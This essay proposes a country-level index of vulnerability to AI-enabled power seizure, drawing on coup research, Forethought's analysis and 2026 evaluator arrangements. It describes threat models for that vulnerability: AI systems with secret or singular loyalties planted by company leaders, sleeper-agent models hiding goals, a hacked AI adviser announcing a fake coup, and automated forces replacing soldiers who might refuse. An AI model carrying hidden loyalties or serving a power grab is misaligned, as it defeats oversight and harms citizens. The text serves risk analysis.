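# Designing a country-level index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

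## What the index would measure

An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure is a proposed score, or small set of scores, for how easily a small group could use artificial intelligence (AI) to take or keep control of a country illegitimately. Country indices already exist for democracy and human development, but there is no established index of this vulnerability. The closest is CORDA, an early pilot covering 27 countries, which Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues describe in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*.

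One reason to build an index is to draw policymakers' attention to the risk. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for measuring who holds power over AI, cites the Human Development Index as a precedent because it got economic policymakers to look beyond income and growth. Policymakers can also use an index to find the weakest part of their own country's defences. Snell and colleagues also argue for an index because evaluations of AI risk tend to look at a model or a company, and existing democracy indices register damage only after it has happened. If an AI-enabled takeover would be harder to undo than earlier takeovers, an index that changes only afterwards is of little use.

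### Coups, executive takeovers and power seizures

In a power seizure, a small group illegitimately takes or entrenches control over a state, by force or by dismantling checks on its power. The two familiar forms are coups and executive takeovers, and scholars have counted coups far more carefully than takeovers.

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the sitting executive. This definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who still update its dataset. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. The definition excludes the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, because giving advice is legal, and the Tanzanian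 army that drove out Idi Amin in 1979, because it was a foreign force.

An executive takeover is a power seizure by a leader already in office, also called a self-coup when it is sudden. Tom Davidson, an AI strategy researcher at Forethought, described the usual course in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then changes the law to shift more and more power to the executive. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, though the change did not happen on any single day. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list because the leader carried them out. An index of power seizure has to include those cases, although leaving them out makes sense in a study of how leaders fall.

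The index also needs a test other than illegality, because a leader who controls parliament can change the law first. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, suggests asking whether a group gained power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts and a free press still check it, and whether it acted openly. Winning an election passes this test, while postponing a mandatory election indefinitely or ignoring court rulings fails it. Many real cases will fall in between, and the index's builders will have to judge them.

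An AI-enabled power seizure is one in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. A junta that uses a chatbot to write its victory broadcast but relies on soldiers to take power does not qualify.

### Why seizures have needed many people

Even a small conspiracy depends on many people going along with it. On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how this works in a military coup. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each wants to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled. They take the radio station and announce that they have the army's backing, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and rely on nobody objecting. Support from a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think.

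An attempt to seize power collapses without cooperation from others. Powell and Thyne record that Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support across the military. Those who succeed still need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because of discontent across society.

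Anthropic describes this dependence on "many hands" as a natural check, because a seizure becomes difficult or impossible when enough soldiers, officials and citizens refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing their work. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could run surveillance that a civil servant might have leaked to a newspaper, and strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, extend the point to generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials. Heads of state have always relied on these people, any of whom might turn on them, and loyal AI systems could make them dispensable as well.

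Davidson uses the United States as an example. Military personnel there strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president planning an executive takeover could expect very little help from them. But Davidson thinks it might be legal under current law to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. He also thinks a takeover wouldn't require the whole force to be automated. It would be enough if 10% of the systems were loyal to the president and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

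### Three risk factors

The fullest account of how this could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They name three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access to powerful systems.

A singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law. It could arise without anyone plotting it. In one scenario from Davidson and his co-authors, an army buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson and his co-authors expect military and government systems to attract a lot of scrutiny, which would make singular loyalties harder to build in. But they worry that leaders with legitimate authority can push hard for such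 loyalties, and that crises weaken scrutiny.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built to obey a particular person and to hide this. The person most likely to create one is the head of an AI company who has already replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. He could order them to build a hidden allegiance to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until one of them was running military equipment. "AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without being noticed, although researchers had already trained "sleeper agent" models that concealed their goals until they could act on them. Outside auditors might miss a secret loyalty if their own AI tools were much weaker than the company's. An index can't count undetected loyalties, so at most it could record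 whether anyone independent has the access and skill to look for them.

Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Access can become concentrated in fewer AI projects as development costs rise, as one project pulls ahead by automating its own research, or as a government merges all the projects into one. It can also become concentrated within a project when AI replaces staff and leaders demand unrestricted versions for themselves. The two kinds of loyalty matter only once armies and ministries use AI, but exclusive access could expose even a country whose government barely uses it.

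The factors also reinforce each other. An executive with sole use of the best research systems is also best placed to plant secret loyalties that others cannot detect.

### Who might try

Forethought considers military officers, heads of state and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled seizure. Officers are the classic coup leaders, but they rarely stage coups in mature democracies, where heads of state are the more pressing concern. On AXRP, Davidson said such countries look much less robust against executive takeovers than against military coups, and cited Hungary as a recent case of checks and balances gradually disappearing.

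A power seizure by company leaders has no real precedent, and it would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition because company leaders are outside the state. Their record of past coups, the best available, also omits self-coups, so it bears directly on only one of the three perpetrators.

Protection against one type of perpetrator can also help another. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that more government oversight of AI companies might make a company power grab harder while making one by government officials easier. A single national score would obscure this tradeoff, which is a fair argument for a small set of scores, perhaps one per type of perpetrator.

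### Vulnerability, likelihood and harm

Vulnerability means how easily a power seizure would succeed if someone tried. It is separate from how likely someone is to try and how bad the result would be. Similarly, a house with an unlocked door is easy to rob even if there are no thieves nearby and little inside worth stealing.

In symbols, the expected harm from one kind of attempt over some period is roughly

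*expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × harm if it succeeds*

where P(success | attempt) is the probability of success given that someone tries. The index is after that middle term alone. To score the first term, its builders would have to rate the ambitions of living politicians and executives, for which no good data exist. The third term would swamp everything else. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country leading AI development, which in 2025 meant the United States, could let the winners effectively control the rest of the world. That is a reason to care a great deal about American locks, but it is no evidence about how good they are.

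The number of attempts to seize power is not entirely separate from a country's vulnerability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if an easy chance came up. If so, vulnerability raises both the number of attempts and their odds of success, and better safeguards reduce both.

### What a composite index is

No single statistic measures vulnerability in this sense, so the natural tool is a composite index, which combines indicators of different things into one score. An indicator is one measured variable, and a component is a group of indicators that stands for one part of the concept. For example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index has four components. One of them, the creation of technology, has two indicators: patents granted per person, and royalty and licence income from abroad per person.

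The usual guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another statistically.
5. Normalise them, that is, convert different units to a common scale.
6. Weight them and combine them into one score.
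7. Test how much the result changes under other choices.
8. Go back to the underlying data to see what drives each score.
9. Compare the index with other published measures.
10. Present the results.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into a single index. Supporters think a summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the media and policymakers, while opponents would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they find any weighting arbitrary. The OECD handbook describes this dispute without taking a side, but it warns that an index with a weak theoretical framework or poor data can produce disputable policy messages however good the statistics are. It leaves the framework to each builder and their peers, so most of the burden in building a power-seizure index falls on the first step, developing that framework.

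### An outcome nobody has observed

The central difficulty for the index is that no fully AI-enabled power seizure has ever happened. Its builders therefore cannot use past events to estimate how much weight to give each indicator, or to check whether countries with high scores had more seizures. By contrast, according to Forethought, there were over 200 successful ordinary coups between 1950 and 2010, enough for researchers to look for the conditions that preceded them.

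Past seizures of power can substitute for data on AI-enabled ones, but they may mislead about what protects a country. Plotters used to need many people's cooperation, and much of a country's protection depended on people who could refuse, such as officers who would not follow an illegal order. If AI makes those people unnecessary, the old safeguards could stop working while the country still scores well on the indicators for them.

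Some people doubt that AI will ever be capable enough for any of this to matter. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, describes several reasons for doubt. Abilities like persuasion may have a low ceiling, AI that speeds up AI research may not give anyone a runaway lead, and people who fear that their systems might turn on them may not dare to use them in a power grab. Opinions on timing also vary widely. In one survey, top AI researchers gave even odds of AI automating every human task by 2047, but of it automating every occupation only by 2116, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge the disagreement and say AI would need capabilities "far beyond" those of April 2025 to raise coup risk notably, though AI has advanced a long way since then.

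If the sceptics about AI capability are right, the AI half of the index would measure very little, and the rest would be a fairly ordinary index of coup and takeover risk. Another doubt on the 80,000 Hours list is that existing institutions, at least in places like the United States, may be strong enough to prevent misuse by default. This is a claim about vulnerability, so a country where it is true should get a low score.

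## Countries, AI companies or alliances: what to score

An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure could miss part of the risk if it scores only countries, the unit used by CORDA and by indices of democracy and human development. A few companies make the AI that most governments would use, and the rules inside those companies may matter as much as a country's own constitution.

### The case for countries

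A power seizure is by definition the seizure of a state, and most of the things that stop one are national. Armies have national chains of command, and a court in one country can't overrule another country's president. Political data are also published by country, including Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts and figures on courts, elections and military spending. An index built on any other unit would require collecting most of its political data from scratch.

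Governments can also act on a national score. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several providers, prevent any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Researchers could check whether a country does these things, and its parliament could fix most of the gaps by passing laws.

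Alliances are much weaker candidates for scoring. NATO has no government to overthrow, and the European Union has no army of its own. They matter mainly as sources of AI.

### Where the AI comes from

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Most other states use foreign models, often through cloud services that run them on computers the supplier owns or rents. Even a Portuguese ministry with excellent auditors has no automatic right to inspect the American company that built its software.

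Some of the most important facts are not specific to any one country. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if a single project develops frontier AI than if several do, but the number of projects is the same for Portugal as for Peru, so it can't help rank them. Forethought also argues that a seizure in the leading country could reach the rest of the world. If so, Portugal's safety depends partly on American courts and companies, which an index built only from Portuguese data would miss.

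National averages can also hide dangerous uses of AI in a single institution. A government might have 20 ministries, 19 of which use no AI, while the interior ministry runs all its surveillance on systems that obey the minister. On average its ministries would be 5% automated, which sounds harmless. An average can also hide the risk from one region's police force, or from one firm that hosts the data of every public agency. Index builders can reduce this problem by scoring the agencies that can coerce people separately from those that run libraries or pay pensions.

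### How real is foreign dependence?

In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two leading AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

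Anthropic had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, the controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

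US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers described this power as a "kill switch". OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

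This is strong evidence that one government can cut off everyone else from a leading model within hours, but weaker evidence of how much harm that would do. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a foreign ministry could have switched to an older one, and nobody was trying to seize power. A good indicator of dependence would therefore record both how much an agency buys from a supplier and how quickly it could replace that supplier.

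Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest two ratios that could serve as a starting point. They are the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from sovereign sources and, for each generation of models, the share of the frontier models available to the country that are its own. Both run from 0, for complete dependence, to 1. Clancy and Naugle present them as notional measures to be refined and calculated later.

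Anyone calculating these ratios would have to decide what counts as sovereign. An American-owned data centre outside Lisbon is on Portuguese soil, but its owner would still have to obey orders from Washington. Conversely, a foreign model that a ministry has downloaded and runs on its own machines counts as foreign in the second ratio, even though nobody can easily take it back.

The ratios also leave out how concentrated the foreign supply is. Suppose Portugal's ministries rent all their AI from four American companies in equal parts. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and falls as the market spreads out. By company, Portugal's figure would be

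*4 × 0.25² = 0.25*

which is the lowest figure possible with four suppliers. By the country whose government can give the suppliers orders, it would be 1. After June 2026 the second figure is the more worrying one, so the builders should calculate both. They could also treat the European Union as one supplier country in a further version, because Portugal is presumably less exposed to a French supplier than to an American one. How much less depends on how safe France is.

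Dependence on foreign AI may not make a country more vulnerable overall, because it can protect the country from its own leader while exposing it to a foreign company or government. A Portuguese prime minister who wanted to use an American model to track opponents would need the supplier to keep providing it, and the supplier could refuse. A prime minister with a loyal home-grown model would not face that obstacle. The protection depends on the supplier's willingness to refuse, and a friendly foreign government might press the supplier to cooperate. This is another reason to keep a separate score for each type of perpetrator, since the same indicator could lower one score and raise another.

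### Scoring relations between actors

If so much depends on who supplies whom, index builders could score relations between actors instead of the actors themselves. Rachel Kim and four co-authors propose this in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, published in October 2025. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they treat power as something one actor has over another. They think looking for a single number for an actor's total power is futile, because a company may have a lot of power over universities and little over its regulator.

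They describe each relation along six dimensions. The June order makes a convenient example, with the US government as A and Anthropic as B:

| Dimension | Meaning | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | A directive to the company |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Whom Anthropic serves |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of those actions | Very far: Anthropic complied the same day |
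| Cost to A | What exerting influence costs | Little money, some criticism from abroad |
| Cost to B | What complying or refusing costs | Lost service for customers, or breaking the law |

Kim and co-authors start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 one-way relations with six entries each, or 72 entries in total. If the technology sector were split into ten companies, and all the world's governments were still counted as one actor, there would be 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries.

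To fill in the details, they recommend the Delphi method. Experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's views after each round, until their answers settle. The experts would come from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and would decide which actors to include, which indicators to use and how to handle missing data. Anonymity matters more than usual here, because a community group may not speak freely in front of a technology company that has power over it.

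The proposal is a framework and does not yet score any relation. A panel might agree on the dimensions but disagree badly about the scores, especially for "degree", which measures how much A changes the odds of something B might have done anyway.

Kim and co-authors accept that some disparities of power are desirable, such as a government's greater power to make rules. A state that regulates its AI companies firmly has a lot of power over them, which may make it safer from a company takeover. The six dimensions help describe who could pressure whom, but a large disparity doesn't necessarily mean high vulnerability.

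### What outsiders can check inside a company

Forethought's recommendations for AI developers would make a reasonable checklist for scoring companies. It recommends that developers have rules against helping with coups, let independent groups test whether models follow those rules, audit models for secret loyalties, keep security tight enough to restrain their own executives, and share their strongest capabilities with several outside parties. A researcher can check from public documents whether a company has published rules, but it is much harder to know from outside whether its security would stop the chief executive.

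Independent evaluators can help with this, and two leading companies let some in in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, could now work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand.

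METR's report of 5 November, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, is a useful test of how much outsiders learn this way. The rate of improvement bears on whether one company could pull far ahead of the rest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and no payment from Anthropic. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore get an estimate from people who saw the evidence, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

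OpenAI announced a similar scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the scheme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

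A yes-or-no indicator for "has outside evaluators" would give both companies the same score. A better indicator would grade the terms: whether evaluators can publish without a veto, whom they can talk to, how long they stay and who pays them. By that standard, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a mixed case, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI with restricted access but had the right to explain the restrictions publicly.

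It also matters what an evaluation tests for. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. That overlaps only partly with secret loyalties, because a model that secretly serves the chief executive may be working as its builder intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody forced OpenAI to embed evaluators, which suggests that a company's score could drop quickly if it lost interest.

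### Three designs, tried on the United States and Portugal

The simplest design is a country score that includes an indicator of dependence on foreign AI. It works tolerably for Portugal, where the indicator would at least show that the country is exposed, though not which companies it relies on or how well they are run. It works badly for the United States, which would look safe on that indicator because it depends little on foreign AI, even though the people best placed to seize power through an AI company live there. The American score also wouldn't reflect the checks inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

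Another option is to score each pair of state and AI supplier. This would capture things about the United States that national statistics miss. For example, when the June controls ended, Anthropic said it would give the government expanded early access to some models, staff to work beside its evaluators and significant computing power for testing. Those terms would matter if an official ever wanted privileged access. But 27 countries and ten suppliers make 270 pairs, and many of the relevant contracts are confidential. The scores would also leave out courts and armies, which are not part of a state's relation with a supplier. And a score for Portugal and Anthropic would have missed the June order, since neither made that decision.

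The third design keeps separate scores for countries and companies. The United States would get a national score for its courts, army and other institutions, and its AI companies would get their own. This would also show the tradeoff that 80,000 Hours describes, because more government control over a company might improve the company's score while worsening the country's. However, separate scores would miss cooperation between the two. A president and a chief executive working together might get around safeguards that look adequate when scored separately. Portugal's score would cover its institutions but not its AI, unless someone also recorded which companies its ministries use.

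Separate scores seem the best of these, provided the builders add that record of suppliers. It would also let them estimate how much risk a country imports:

*imported exposure = sum over supplier countries of (share of AI bought there × vulnerability score of that country)*

Suppose the United States scored 40 out of 100, where higher is worse. If Portugal bought all its AI from American companies, its imported exposure would also be 40. If better American safeguards cut the US score to 30, Portugal's imported exposure would fall to 30 without Portugal doing anything. The index's builders should report imported exposure beside Portugal's own score and not add the two, because they measure different events.

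The formula is crude. It assumes that whoever seized power in a supplier country would use its AI supply to pressure other countries, and it leaves out the United States for any country that buys no American AI. If Forethought is right about how far the leading country could dominate the others, leaving out the United States is a mistake.

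## Whether AI raises or lowers vulnerability, and how to measure it

AI adoption by a country's government, police and armed forces would be a misleading indicator for the index, because the same AI system can make one kind of power seizure harder and another easier.

Suppose Portugal's interior ministry buys software that maps who phones whom and flags unusual patterns. The software would make it harder for colonels to organise a coup unnoticed, but easier for a prime minister to rule without parliament, because it could also show which judges talk to journalists.

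### What AI does for each perpetrator

Surveillance used to take a very large staff. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, Portugal would need about 160,000 spies. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that the think tank CNAS (2020) excerpts, the same researchers point out that a government pays no wages when software reads people's messages or tracks their movements.

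Cheap surveillance helps a government find plotters in its own ranks, but it is even more useful to a leader who is plotting to seize power himself. According to Frantz and colleagues, China's government often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored so it can monitor local officials. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, cites Xu Xu's finding that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, which lets a dictator spend less on buying support.

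Automated administration mainly helps the leader in office. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could audit every opponent's taxes and leave his friends alone, without breaking any tax law. Automation is most dangerous in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

Automated forces remove the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. This clearly raises vulnerability if the head of government controls the machines. Whether it makes a military coup easier depends on the chain of command. A general who commands a thousand armed drones doesn't have to persuade a thousand soldiers to join a coup, but can't use the drones if every order needs a civilian minister's approval.

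| Perpetrator | Surveillance | Automated administration | Automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military officers | Lowers vulnerability: plotters are easier to spot | Raises it: ministries could keep running if officials refused to serve a junta | Depends: raises it if a few officers control the machines, lowers it if civilians must approve orders |
| Leader in office | Raises it: opponents and disloyal insiders are easier to find | Raises it: fewer officials can refuse, delay or leak | Raises it: no soldiers to refuse |
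| AI company leaders | Unclear: the state can watch the company, but the company may run the system | Raises it: a secret loyalty could spread through the government | Raises it: a secret loyalty or a break-in could give them an army |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, automated ministries would make a coup harder if civilians kept the passwords and locked the junta out. The leader's row is the most consistent, so more government AI probably makes a mature democracy more vulnerable, since executive takeovers are the bigger worry there. In a country with a history of coups, more government AI could raise or lower vulnerability.

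Averaging the scores for different kinds of power seizure would hide such changes. Suppose the Portuguese software lowers the country's score for a military coup from 60 to 50 and raises its score for an executive takeover from 40 to 50. The average stays at 50.

### Evidence from surveillance and digital government

The signs in the table come from reasoning about mechanisms, though researchers have tested parts of the surveillance and administration columns, most carefully for facial recognition in China.

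*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI, identified from almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Using only the variation in unrest that weather helps explain, to rule out other local changes, gave a higher estimate of 0.35 to 0.38.

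It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most AI. The researchers therefore asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

*unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (AI stock × weather) + controls*

with every variable in standard deviations. They found b ≈ 0.92 and c ≈ −0.23. In a prefecture with average AI, a one-unit rise in protest-friendly weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, the effect was about 0.69, a quarter lower. The estimate of c is fairly imprecise, and in the basic version it reaches only the 10% level of statistical significance. But AI that public banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign that well-run cities buy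 more technology.

The finding about staff may matter most for the index because it is a small, measured case of AI reducing the number of people a state needs to keep control. A year after buying the AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues studied protests, though, and their data include no attempts to seize the Chinese state. A technology that deters street protests may do little to stop a general from staging a coup. They also don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

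Frantz and colleagues asked a broader question, whether digital repression helps dictatorships last. They built a score from six expert ratings of how far a government censors, monitors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and promotes social media that it controls. From 2001 to 2017, 41 of the regimes they studied collapsed. The average chance of collapse in a given year was 3.7%, and a regime with a score one unit higher (slightly more than a standard deviation) was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse.

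That would cut the risk by about a third, but the result is fragile. Within each regime over time, more digital repression had almost no effect on survival, and the difference between regimes was not significant in two other standard statistical models. Durable dictatorships may simply use more digital repression. The evidence on protest is firmer. A one-unit rise in a regime's digital repression score lowered the chance of any protest in a year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%.

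Protests are now a bigger threat to dictators than coups. By the same researchers' count, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that protests ended rose from 16% to 23%. For the index, these results are evidence of how long a leader can keep power he has already seized, but they are little evidence of how easily someone could seize it. Much of the repression also didn't involve AI, since even a government with little technical capacity, such as Eritrea's, can switch off the internet.

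Digital control also fails sometimes. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as places where online protest movements won despite it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that dependence on digital systems will become an authoritarian regime's weak point. If so, a ruler who automates his security forces protects himself from disloyal soldiers but becomes more exposed to hackers. A simple measure of AI adoption would miss this trade-off.

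The third study, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), examined ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 country-year observations. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, listed any incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was a United Nations score for online public services, from 0 to 1.

When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance that the database listed an incident the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second model's estimate is, but that model relies on only six countries. In years with any incidents, the number per person didn't change noticeably.

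Niu acknowledges that the data can't show whether digitised governments make fewer mistakes or whether fewer of their mistakes become public. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both happened in highly digitised states, and both did harm for a long time with little public attention. The index therefore shouldn't count a short list of reported AI incidents as a sign of safety, because that could reward governments for hiding their failures.

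None of these studies observed anyone using AI to seize power, and none covers automated forces. They also don't test whether surveillance exposes plotting officers, so the table's one clear reduction in vulnerability is based only on reasoning.

### Why preparedness scores measure something else

Several organisations already publish AI scores by country, but these don't necessarily measure vulnerability to a power seizure. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and is meant to show how ready an economy is to adopt AI and benefit from it. Its 2023 scores are 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China.

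Preparedness scores don't measure who controls a country's AI, so it makes no sense to count them as either a danger or a protection. Counting them as a danger would make the United States look more exposed than China, while counting them as a protection would make China look the most exposed of the three countries merely because its economy was less ready for AI. France's score of 0.70 would barely change if its president gained sole power to alter the instructions of every police AI system.

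Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, compared the same three countries using OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators. The indicators describe resources fairly well, but they largely don't measure whether anyone with authority can correct a harmful system or whether the country has a workable alternative to it. Tran also warns against an index in which technical capability and public accountability can substitute for each other.

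The CORDA pilot relies much less on general AI scores. According to *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, 29 of its 117 indicators concern AI and 88 concern the health of democracy, on the reasoning that AI mostly amplifies weaknesses a state already has. This reasoning seems right for executive takeovers, but less so for a seizure by a company, which could threaten even a country whose courts and elections work well.

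### Five indicators of who controls AI

AI control concentration is a better thing to measure than AI adoption. It means how few people can direct the AI systems that matter for force, administration and information in a country. The mechanisms above suggest five indicators, but hardly any ready-made data exist for them.

| Indicator | What to record | Source today |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do without human assent | How many people a seizure would still need | None; procurement records and expert ratings help a little |
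| People able to change instructions | The smallest group that could do it unchecked | None; agencies would have to open their access records |
| Independent suppliers | Separate underlying models behind police, military and intelligence systems | Procurement records, where they are public |
| Access for courts, legislatures and the press | Legal rights to inspect, plus the staff and tools to use them | Laws are public; no dataset compares access in practice |
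| Gap between internal and public models | Months of delay, or difference in test scores | None that covers every company; some announcements and evaluators' reports |

To measure how much of a seizure could be carried out without human assent, the index's builders could list the jobs it would require, such as detaining opponents, controlling crowds, guarding the parliament and freezing bank accounts. For each job, experts would judge whether a person must approve every action, can only stop the system, or has no role.

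A simple calculation shows why the number of people left matters more than the percentage of work that AI does. Suppose a seizure needs 50 people, and each independently goes along with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them do is

*0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005*

or half a percent. If AI does a fifth of the work and 40 people remain, the chance is still only 1.5%. If AI does four-fifths and 10 people remain, it is 35%. Real plotters are not independent, because they watch what the others do, so the exact numbers mean little. But a country could automate a good deal with little effect and then become much more vulnerable as the last few jobs go.

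The partial substitutes all record whether a technology is present. Beraja and colleagues, for example, traced exports partly through a Carnegie Endowment bibliography of 1,300 citations on government purchases of AI surveillance, covering 75 countries. Such a list could show that a country's police bought a system, but not whether an officer must approve the system's actions.

The index should record the smallest number of people who could change an AI system's instructions with nobody else able to stop them. A raw count of everyone with access can make control look more widely shared than it is. If forty administrators can each rewrite the police software alone, a plotter needs only one of them, whereas he needs three if every change requires three people from different offices. Forethought's proposal for military AI would raise this minimum, because orders would pass through several officials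 or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

The count should include people who control what a system shows to decision-makers. Niu gives an example from China's Tang dynasty, whose emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders quickly. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and their office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor's. Whoever sets the rules for an AI system that ranks and summarises a minister's documents has a similar advantage.

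To measure supplier independence, the index's builders should count underlying models as well as contractors. Five defence firms that all build on the same company's model are close to being a single supplier, because a secret loyalty in that model could reach all five products. Forethought adds that if one project's AI designs most military systems, those systems may share software, so a few flaws could let a hacker into most of them.

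Variety also matters for AI that only gives advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coup plotters have long seized radio stations to create the same impression. Deceiving officers through AI would be much harder if the army used three unrelated advisers.

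Having more AI suppliers makes it harder for one company's leaders to control a state's systems. But a head of government who wants obedient AI needs only one willing supplier, and he is more likely to find one among ten than among two. The indicator should probably count fully in the company score and much less in the score for executive takeover.

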